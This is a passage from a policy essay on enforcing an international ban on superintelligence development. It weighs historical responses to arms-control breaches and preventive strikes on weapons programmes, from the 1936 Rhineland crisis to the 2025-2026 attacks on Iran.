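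American promises are more likely to prevent a Chinese attack if China doubts that the United States will become dominant. Suppose, for illustration, that China would attack if it saw more than an 8 percent chance of being trampled. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that dominance is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 40 percent chance that a dominant United States would trample it. The overall risk is then 10 percent, so China attacks. If American promises halve the last estimate to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 5 percent and China holds back. But if China is certain that the United States will become dominant, the same promises only reduce the risk from 40 percent to 20 percent, and China still attacks.

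Reassurance therefore works best while superintelligence seems distant or doubtful, and less well as an American project nears success. Promises from the White House might also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

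A promise not to dominate other countries would not reassure a government that fears, as MIRI does, that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. It could even make a ban harder to enforce. Katzke and Futerman expect fear of a Chinese attack to discourage the United States from racing, and Plan A depends on China being frightened enough to sacrifice its own data centres. The more China trusted American promises, the less likely it would be to attack or to make that sacrifice, and a later American president who wanted to race would have less reason to fear a Chinese response.

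## What states did when arms agreements and red lines were broken

Every plan described so far depends on how governments would respond to a breach they knew about, a decision they have faced many times with other weapons. In January 1961, diplomats negotiating a ban on nuclear tests were arguing mainly about how to detect secret ones. In *After Detection*, the defence analyst Fred Iklé (1961) asked what would happen once a violation was detected. He argued that even a high chance of getting caught won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. He had already made the case in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960).

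*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) summarises why Iklé expected democracies to hesitate to punish a breach. The injured government has to convince its own voters that the breach happened, with evidence they accept as "authoritative and impartial". Its other business with the violator may seem more important than punishing something already done. It can't rely on world opinion to punish the violator, because people soon forget. A serious response also requires what Iklé called a double sacrifice, since taxpayers must pay for more weapons and then live with a more intense arms race.

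Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance after a violation and punishing the violator. If the injured country only builds the weapons it would have had without the treaty, the violator is no worse off than if nobody had signed, and may have gained a head start. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Governments that responded to a forbidden training run by restarting their own runs would be making this mistake. But by punishment, Iklé meant rearming well beyond the old balance, which is much less drastic than bombing the violator.

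Forty years later, Roberts added two difficulties. First, many American allies had stopped trusting American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of spreading toxins in Asia and failed to prove it. Some governments also found it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it. Second, members of a treaty care most about cheating in their own region. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's.

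### The Rhineland, 1936

The Versailles Treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred it from the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France and Belgium. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study of four broken agreements, describes how Britain and France gradually stopped enforcing the treaty. At first their threats worked. In 1920 they threatened to occupy more German territory unless the army shrank, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. Another ultimatum worked in 1921. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, though over unpaid reparations rather than weapons.

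The Allies then tired of enforcing Germany's disarmament. Their inspectors reported in December 1924 that Germany was rebuilding its general staff and keeping too much military equipment. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, told parliament about the army's secret cooperation with Russia. A month later the Allies disbanded the inspection commissions anyway, with most of the complaints unresolved.

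In March 1935, Hitler publicly renounced the Treaty of Versailles's limits on Germany's military and announced an army of 500,000. Britain, France and Italy objected, but three months later Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's, including submarines, which the treaty had banned.

On 7 March 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland, breaking both the Treaty of Versailles and the Locarno Treaty of 1925. Germany had signed Locarno willingly, unlike Versailles. Within a few weeks the force numbered about 100,000, including local police and paramilitaries absorbed into the army, according to a 1955 U.S. Naval Institute article. France seemed ready to act if Britain joined in, but the British government suggested that the League of Nations should handle the matter. French commanders greatly overestimated the German army, and many people in Britain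 saw little wrong with Germany stationing troops on its own soil.

Koch and colleagues write that historians agree a French or British attack would have succeeded quickly when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, most likely because the Germans would have withdrawn. Some historians think the troops had orders to fight as they fell back, so people might still have died. The breach was public, Germany was weaker than France and Britain and had no nuclear weapons, and a treaty supported France's position. France still did not attack, because the troops were not yet hurting anyone and an attack would have started a war immediately. When Britain and France went to war with Germany in 1939, Germany was far stronger.

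### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which bans developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons but has no inspectors. Over the next few years, it built up a secret germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian medical research.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The United States concluded that the anthrax came from a weapons facility, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. But the United States had no proof that would have convinced doubters, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

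Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described work on weapons using plague. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, made the kind of calculation Iklé had predicted. They raised the work with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they wanted his help in ending the Cold War and reuniting Germany, and a public scandal might have weakened him.

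American and British experts visited some of the Soviet biological weapons sites in 1991, but their hosts were evasive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits. The process stalled within a few years, with Russia's military laboratories still closed to outsiders. American officials say Russia still has an offensive programme.

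Of all these cases, this one most resembles a great power breaching an AI ban. The Soviet Union, a nuclear power, hid banned work on germ weapons behind civilian research, and those weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people. The governments that found out responded with private complaints and site visits. But they had less reason for alarm than MIRI's drafters think a training run would give them. The germs could kill people abroad on a large scale only if the Soviet Union chose to use them, and the threat of nuclear retaliation discouraged that.

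### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to put their early-warning radars on their borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country might help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and did not face outwards.

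The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites. Soviet participants later said they had chosen the site because building there was cheaper than in the frozen north, so the breach was deliberate but was little evidence of any plan for a nationwide defence. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders expected an American reaction they could live with and did not count on keeping the radar secret.

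The Reagan administration demanded that the Soviet Union tear down the radar but continued to observe the treaty. American officials also told Moscow that the United States would sign no new agreements on strategic or space weapons until the Soviets corrected the violation. In September 1989, Gorbachev agreed to destroy the radar, and a month later his foreign minister publicly admitted that it had broken the treaty.

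The Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, gave up its forbidden radar without anyone threatening to bomb it. It helped that the United States had something Gorbachev wanted and could withhold it without consulting allies, who doubted that the breach mattered. Koch and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have held out longer under another leader. The United States could also wait six years because the unfinished radar could not operate. Governments facing a training run that would end within months could not wait that long, though they could use similar pressure on a country that was still building the data centre.

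### Russia's 9M729 missile

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed about 2,600 of them within three years of the treaty taking effect (Pifer, 2015, *Calling foul*). The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. Russia later tested the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile within the banned range. American diplomats raised the issue with Moscow in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department first made public its finding that Russia had violated the treaty (Arms Control Association, *INF Treaty Impasse*).

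That month a congressional subcommittee held a hearing with Iklé's question in its title. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015), gives a good idea of which responses seemed possible. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, didn't want the United States to leave the treaty, because Russia itself wanted to be rid of it. Jim Thomas, a defence analyst, suspected Russia of "salami slicing", breaking the treaty through small, ambiguous infractions, and wanted the United States to prepare missiles of the same kind as Russia's. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, wanted Germany, Italy, China and others within the missile's range to complain as well, and none of the three suggested destroying the Russian missiles.

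A Pentagon official promised Congress that the violation "will not be ignored", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But in February 2015 the Obama administration was still putting off the military and economic countermeasures it had warned of in December, according to Roll Call's *State Enforces Cold War Nuclear Arms Pact* (2015). Congress was still hearing advice on how to respond in 2017, when one witness discussed whether to build an equivalent missile or leave a different treaty, New START (*Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose*, 2017).

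The Trump administration increased the pressure on Russia over a missile that violated the INF Treaty. In November 2017, Christopher Ford, then a White House official, revealed the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia had denied that the missile existed. It now admitted to having it but claimed that the range was too short to break the treaty, as Ford recounts in New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*. The United States also put the two design bureaus that made the missile on an export blacklist. New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control*, also by Ford, counts more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials about the violation under two presidents. Russia kept deploying the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine.

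In Iklé's terms, leaving the treaty only restored the balance, because it freed the United States to build the same kind of missile but imposed no further penalty on Russia. Russia also cared more about the issue than the United States did. Rademaker pointed out that China, Iran and North Korea all had such missiles within reach of Russia, while missiles of that range in Russia could hardly reach the United States and mainly endangered American allies. The stakes in an AI crisis might be more even, because an American president would not see a Chinese superintelligence as mainly a problem for allies.

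### Syria's chemical attacks

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons would cross a red line. On 21 August 2013, government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus. The United States estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people, though other counts were lower. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it had accepted an older treaty against using poison gas in war.

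Obama prepared to bomb Syrian military targets. On 29 August the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later, Obama said he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first, and Congress looked likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the middle of 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Bombing could hardly have destroyed as much, and might have released some of it. The threat of force compelled Syria to hand over these chemicals even though Obama was visibly struggling to carry it out.

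The deal did not last. Syria had hidden part of its stock, and in 2015 American officials accused it of using chlorine as a weapon. In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Within three days President Trump responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the aircraft had used, after warning Russian troops there. A year later, after a chemical attack in Douma killed about 40 people, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

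These strikes show that governments will sometimes use force over a known breach when footage has shown it killing people and the violator has little ability to retaliate. Even then, the governments that struck Syria tried to avoid hitting Russian forces there. The first strike did not deter the Syrian government for long, since the attack on Douma came only a year later. Nobody has confirmed another attack on that scale since the second strike, but by then the Syrian government was winning the war and had less use for gas.

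### What the record shows about force

| Breach | When other governments knew | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German troops enter the Rhineland, 1936 | Immediately | Protested | Germany kept its troops there |
| Soviet biological weapons programme, after 1972 | Suspicion from 1979, inside evidence from 1989 | Complained in private, then visited sites | Russia admitted it in 1992 but kept military laboratories closed |
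| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | Refused to sign new arms agreements | Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to destroy it |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Raised with Russia in 2013, made public in 2014 | Held talks, blacklisted the makers, left the treaty | Russia kept the missile |
| Syria's sarin attack, 2013 | Within days | Threatened airstrikes, then made a deal | Syria gave up most of its stock and hid some |
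| Syria's chemical attacks, 2017 and 2018 | Within days | Fired missiles at a few sites | Syria used gas again after the first strike |

Nobody attacked the Soviet Union or Russia over any of its three breaches, and there is little sign that anyone seriously considered it. That fits the sceptics' prediction. Koch and colleagues conclude that the difference in stakes and resolve may matter most. In three of their four cases, the violator cared more about keeping the forbidden weapons than the enforcers cared about removing them. Their other cases are North Korea's nuclear programme and Iraq's weapons programmes, over which the United States and Britain invaded in 2003.

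They also conclude that the threat of military action may be the most effective way to bring an unwilling government back into compliance. Their evidence comes from Germany after the First World War, Iraq after the Gulf War and North Korea, none of which had a nuclear force able to strike the enforcers' cities at the time. In the one case where the violator had such a force, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, diplomatic pressure worked.

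*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) uses Versailles and the Soviet violations to argue against any treaty limiting AI. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign and cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. The Soviet record partly supports them, but they ignore Krasnoyarsk, where pressure worked. Koch and colleagues chose only broken agreements, which makes treaties look worse than they are. They admit this but reply that arms agreements nobody has violated are rare.

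No government thought any of these breaches would kill everyone, and this is the largest gap in the record. The cases are therefore much better evidence about leaders who regard a training run as a serious but uncertain danger than about leaders who share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. MIRI can fairly say that its claim is untested.

But leaders must be convinced of a belief like that before they will act on it, and the Rhineland is a discouraging example. Winston Churchill in Britain and Lieutenant-Colonel Charles de Gaulle in France argued early for a firmer line against Hitler. They were right, and the war that followed killed tens of millions of people. The British and French governments had evidence from intelligence reports, open violations and Hitler's speeches, but still judged the danger too uncertain to fight over. Evidence about an unfinished AI system would probably be harder to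 interpret.

### Whether a public threat binds the leader

Iklé thought a government should decide on its response before anyone cheats. Announcing the decision might help the government keep to it. The political scientist James Fearon modelled how this could work in 1994. In his model, two governments are in a public dispute, and at any moment each can attack, back down or hold out. The longer a leader holds out, the more his public will punish him for backing down. Eventually backing down would be worse for him than fighting, so he will no longer do it.

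A government can learn more from a rival's public threat than from a private message, because a leader who backs down publicly risks punishment at home. Fearon argued that democracies have an advantage in making such threats credible, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. But both leaders may commit themselves publicly before either yields, and end up in a war that neither wanted.

In 1997 Fearon compared two ways to make a threat believable. A leader ties his hands when he does something that will hurt him only if he fails to act, such as publicly promising to strike. He sinks costs when he spends money up front that is gone whatever happens later, for example by building bombers and bases for the mission. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing if the other side gives in. But tying hands also leads to war more often, because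 a leader who has done so must fight if his opponent resists.

MIRI's draft agreement mostly works by making it harder for members to back down later. They declare in advance that they may attack anyone who builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky's advice to warn Russia early works the same way. If the United States shut down its own largest training runs, as the draft requires, it would lose that money whether or not it later bombed anyone, so the loss would not force a frightened president to go through with a strike.

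Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, tested in 2007 whether voters punish leaders for empty threats. He gave 1,127 American adults a story in which a country invaded its neighbour and won. The invader's government, motives and military strength varied at random, as did the effect on American interests. In one version, the president said from the start that the United States would stay out. In another, he threatened to send troops but did not send them when the invasion continued.

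Of the respondents, 33 percent disapproved of how the president had handled the situation when he stayed out, compared with 49 percent when he made an empty threat. The threat was the only difference, so the 16-point gap measures the political damage it did. The damage was greater when the president had taken further military steps before backing down, and among politically active people, whom a president has most reason to fear.

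That is a real penalty, but half the respondents still didn't disapprove. The short stories used in these surveys also leave out the excuses a leader would give for backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in a 2012 experiment that people disapproved less of a president who backed down if he said new information had changed his mind. A president could easily use that excuse in an AI crisis, because some experts would always be willing to say that the training run was harmless.

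Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reported in 2011 that they had found hardly any audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders rarely made threats so clear that they could not back down. Voters cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether the president had kept his word. If they thought national honour was at stake, they wanted him to be tough whether or not he had made a threat. The dictators being threatened did not seem to think about democracies' threats as the theory requires.

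Obama's red line in Syria suggests that the public may forgive a president who doesn't carry out a threat. He made the threat publicly, and Syria plainly defied it. Yet the Pew Research Center found in September 2013 that 67 percent of Americans approved of his decision to delay airstrikes and try diplomacy. His critics brought up the red line for years, but most voters had not wanted the strikes in the first place. The public might be just as forgiving of a president who promised to bomb China over a training run and then accepted a weak compromise.

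Pollsters have asked Americans about restricting advanced AI, but seem not to have asked whether the country should go to war to enforce a restriction. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64 percent opposed building superhuman AI, either for good or until there was proof that it was safe and that people could control it. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that most preferred safety measures to an outright ban. The nearest question on enforcement is from a University of Maryland survey about autonomous weapons, in which 74 percent wanted a treaty banning them and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. Respondents could support inspections by such an agency but still oppose airstrikes.

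In a more closely related experiment, published in 2013, Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans whether they would support attacking the nuclear sites of a country described to them as soon to have its first nuclear bomb. Slightly more than half supported an attack when the country was a dictatorship, and about four in ten did when it was a democracy. Support for attacking a country that already had hundreds of warheads would presumably be lower, and voters know much better what a nuclear bomb does than what a superintelligence would do.

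### Whether backing down is remembered

Leaders often say they must carry out a threat because nobody will believe the next one if they don't. If they are right, a president might have reason to bomb a data centre even if he didn't much fear it.

Daryl Press disputed this in his 2005 book *Calculating Credibility*. He read the records of how leaders judged their opponents' threats in three sets of crises: Germany's confrontations with Britain and France before the Second World War, the disputes over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis. If reputation mattered, a government that had backed down should have lost credibility in the next crisis. Press found instead that leaders mostly judged a threat by whether their opponent had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to.

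Press's most striking case is Berlin. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave the city and let each one pass. American and British officials still took his threats more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. The German case is more open to dispute. Hitler told his generals in 1939 that his enemies were "worms" and that he had seen them at Munich, where they had given in to him the year before. Press replies that German leaders spent much more time discussing how few troops Britain and France could send.

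Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2015 that studies of officials' papers from a crisis can miss the effects of reputation. Rivals may already have considered a government's reputation for giving in when they decided to start the dispute, so the papers may hardly mention it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo instead used a large database of military disputes since 1816 to see which countries faced new challenges. Countries that had backed down were more likely to face them than countries that had stood firm, and the challenges did not come only from the same opponent or over the same issue.

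Their statistics cover many more cases than Press's archives, but can't fully separate the effects of reputation and weakness. A country may back down because it is weak, and others may challenge it later for the same reason. They controlled for military strength, but no database records everything a rival's intelligence agency knows.

The two findings can both be true, because they concern different decisions. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo study whether a government starts a dispute, and Press studies how leaders judge a threat once they are in a serious dispute. If members of an AI ban ignored the first few violations, more governments might try small ones. But Chinese leaders deciding whether to continue a large training run under an American threat would probably think mainly about what American bombers could reach and how much the president feared the project. They would learn little about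 either from an earlier American strike on a data centre in a small, non-nuclear country.

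## When states attacked another country's weapons programme and when they held back

Governments have rarely used force over broken arms agreements, but they have attacked foreign nuclear programmes more often than that record suggests. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft bombed a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, delaying production by a few months. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s.

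Raids like these are poor evidence of whether a government would start a war over a weapons programme. Attacks that broke even an uneasy peace are better evidence, as are attacks that leaders considered and rejected.

### The theory of preventive war

Fearon argued in 1995 that preventive war happens because a country about to become stronger cannot bind itself to keep its promises. It can offer its rival a fair deal today, but it could demand a better one once it is stronger, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

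Suppose two countries share something that yields 100 a year for ten years, and in peacetime each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war. The stronger country has a 70 percent chance of winning today, but in a year its rival will have a new weapon that cuts this to 30 percent. The winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose 100 from the fighting.

If the stronger country attacks now, it can expect 70 percent of 1,000, minus the 100 it loses by fighting, which is 600. If it waits, it gets at most 100 in the first year, even if the rival gives up its whole share, and then 30 a year for nine years. That totals 370, so it attacks. Both countries would do better if they kept to a 65 to 35 split of the yield for all ten years. The stronger one would get 650 and the rival 350, compared with the 200 that the rival can expect from war. They fight because nobody can make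 the rival keep to its 35 percent share once it has the weapon.

The losses from war also matter. If the stronger country lost 400 by fighting, it could expect only 300 from an attack and would put up with the new weapon.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2014 that a country usually chooses whether to start a weapons programme, and would not start one if it knew that an attack would follow. If outsiders could see every programme clearly, the threat of attack alone would prevent any programme that they would fight to stop. In their theory, war comes from uncertainty. A government may start a secret programme hoping to avoid detection, and a suspicious rival may attack a country that has no programme at all.

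In a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, one state works towards nuclear weapons over several years while another tracks its progress with imperfect intelligence. Many programmes fail on their own, so the second state has little reason to start a war early. It waits until it thinks the weapon is close. If it misjudges the time left, it can start a needless war or let the other state finish first.

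By this reasoning, good inspections could make an AI ban safer for everyone, because governments would be less tempted to cheat and less likely to attack by mistake. But these models all apply even without a treaty, because the attacker is protecting itself.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected the reactor, had not found Iraq in breach. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, justified the attack by saying that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, would have produced several bombs, and that "this country and this people would have been lost". Iraq had fought Israel in the Arab-Israeli wars of 1948 and 1973.

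In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the Air Force could easily have destroyed it, but that an attack without warning or a public justification would have caused "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but had not found the other parts of a weapons programme.

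Israel bombed the Syrian reactor on its own in September 2007. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate. Few foreign leaders complained. In 2011, almost four years after the strike, the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

The United States was far better able to destroy the reactor than Israel, and had much the same evidence. Israel attacked because a Syrian bomb would have threatened it directly. Bush saw such a bomb as a serious problem in a distant region, and he was already fighting an unpopular war in Iraq over weapons that had turned out not to exist.

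### Iraq and the UN resolutions

The 1991 Gulf War and its aftermath are the closest historical example of enforcing a ban by force. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under international inspection. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States fired cruise missiles in January 1993 at a factory that served Iraq's uranium enrichment programme. Fuhrmann describes the strike as punishment for Iraq's failure to comply. American and British forces bombed Iraq again in December 1998 with the declared aim of weakening its weapons programmes, though only one of their targets seems to have mattered to the nuclear programme.

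In November 2002, the Security Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final chance to comply. Inspectors returned and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. They argued that earlier resolutions authorised force, but most of the Council disagreed.

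American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Saddam had obstructed inspectors partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion as an example of a war caused by uncertainty. The invasion also shows the danger of treating obstruction as proof of a violation. A government that shuts out AI inspectors might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might be hiding that its AI is less advanced than its rivals think.

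The resolutions gave the invaders a legal argument, which mattered especially to Britain, but they explain the timing of the invasion less well. Iraq had kept inspectors out since 1998, and the United States had responded with sanctions and limited bombing. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders became much less willing to accept the risk. In October 2002, Bush warned that the final proof might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud".

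### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in two decades, according to Outlook India's *US-Israel Attack On Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later.

The attack may not have been enforcement, despite its timing. The finding was about Iran's failure to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel's leaders had warned for years that an Iranian bomb could destroy their country, and an operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. Iran was also in the middle of nuclear talks with the United States, as Dawn's *Israel, US bomb Iran* (2026) points out.

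The next attack also interrupted negotiations. On 27 February 2026, Oman, the mediator, said that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) reports that Israel's defence minister called the strike "preemptive". But the American aims listed in The Indian Express' *Iran–Israel war* (2026) went well beyond nuclear weapons. They included destroying Iran's missiles, neutralising its navy and ending its support for allied armed groups. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid Iran to have missiles or a navy, or to support such groups.

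Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said Washington had acted partly because it expected Israel to attack soon anyway. Israel, which had more at stake, drew in its stronger ally, whereas the sceptics about enforcement assume that each ally will wait for another to strike.

The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared that year and inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States and Israel hit Natanz again in March 2026. In autumn 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

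The fate of the uranium is much less clear. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By 13 November 2026, the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). By the agency's usual measure, the highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted the material, but it has not said that Iran is building a bomb.

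Inspectors visited the power station at Bushehr in September 2026, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council (*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Murphy, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors cannot return until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. The heaviest fighting stopped in April, but negotiations have stalled.

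Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, and The Business Times notes that attacks have followed the inspectors' findings twice in 18 months. An AI ban enforced by bombing could have the same problem, because a government that expects an unfavourable report to lead to an airstrike has a reason to expel the inspectors, even if its breach is minor.

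### China before its first nuclear test

American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the decade. Another official remembered him musing that "an anonymous airplane" might destroy the facilities.

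In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that the bomb would make China "more restrained". American officials then explored other methods. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces, drew up a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack. Taiwan's government offered commandos. Kennedy asked whether anyone could really fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a suspected plutonium site deep inside China, without losing the planes.

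Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued for restraint in two studies. In 1963 he wrote that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states". American forces could devastate China, while China could not yet strike the United States, so he expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious.

In April 1964 he examined an attack on China's nuclear facilities in more detail. He warned that the United States might not know where all the important facilities were. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences in that time. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

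Johnson also thought that foreign opinion might support an attack if worldwide arms agreements existed and China was openly flouting them. MIRI's drafters hope that a ban on superintelligence would make force more acceptable in a similar way. But Johnson expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate the agreements, and foreign support would not have resolved his other objections to an attack.

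On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test its bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed that day. They remained willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, but its ambassador showed no interest when they approached him ten days later. Burr and Richelson explain the decision mainly by Johnson's wish to avoid war with China. Johnson was also running for re-election as the peace candidate.

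China tested its bomb on 16 October. It contained enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. The uranium probably came from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had thought China might never finish. He had thought saboteurs could feasibly attack Baotou, but destroying that site alone would not have stopped the test.

### Targets that already had nuclear weapons

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union after its first nuclear test in 1949. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and President Truman's administration disowned his remarks. A secret policy review, NSC-68, had already rejected the idea that spring. It concluded that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would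 find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

Soviet leaders faced a similar choice over China in 1969, when troops from the two countries fought along their border. China had tested several nuclear weapons but had few means of delivering them. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Burr and Richelson say it is still unclear whether Moscow intended to attack.

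The best-known account of the decision is second-hand, from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He wrote that the leadership was divided, and that General Nikolai Ogarkov warned that a few nuclear bombs could not defeat a country of China's size and might leave the Soviet Union in an endless war. China agreed to border talks that October, possibly because of the threats, but it did not give up its nuclear weapons.

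Neither case involved a nuclear power that was about to gain dominance over another, which is the situation MAIM addresses. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders said it would allow the United States to strike first and escape retaliation. They responded with diplomacy and plans to overwhelm the defences, and did not bomb American laboratories. However, many Soviet scientists doubted the system would ever work, and it would have taken decades to build. An AI project that seemed months from success would leave less time for diplomacy or countermeasures.

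### Targets that could retaliate without a nuclear arsenal

In 1994, North Korea had enough plutonium for at most one or two bombs. Inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material, and it had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That spring it began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, which would have given it plutonium for several more bombs. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later said his government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

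The Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon and was confident it would work. But North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a full war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Perry recommended sanctions and reinforcements before any strike. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and brought back an offer to freeze the programme, which became the basis of a formal agreement in October.

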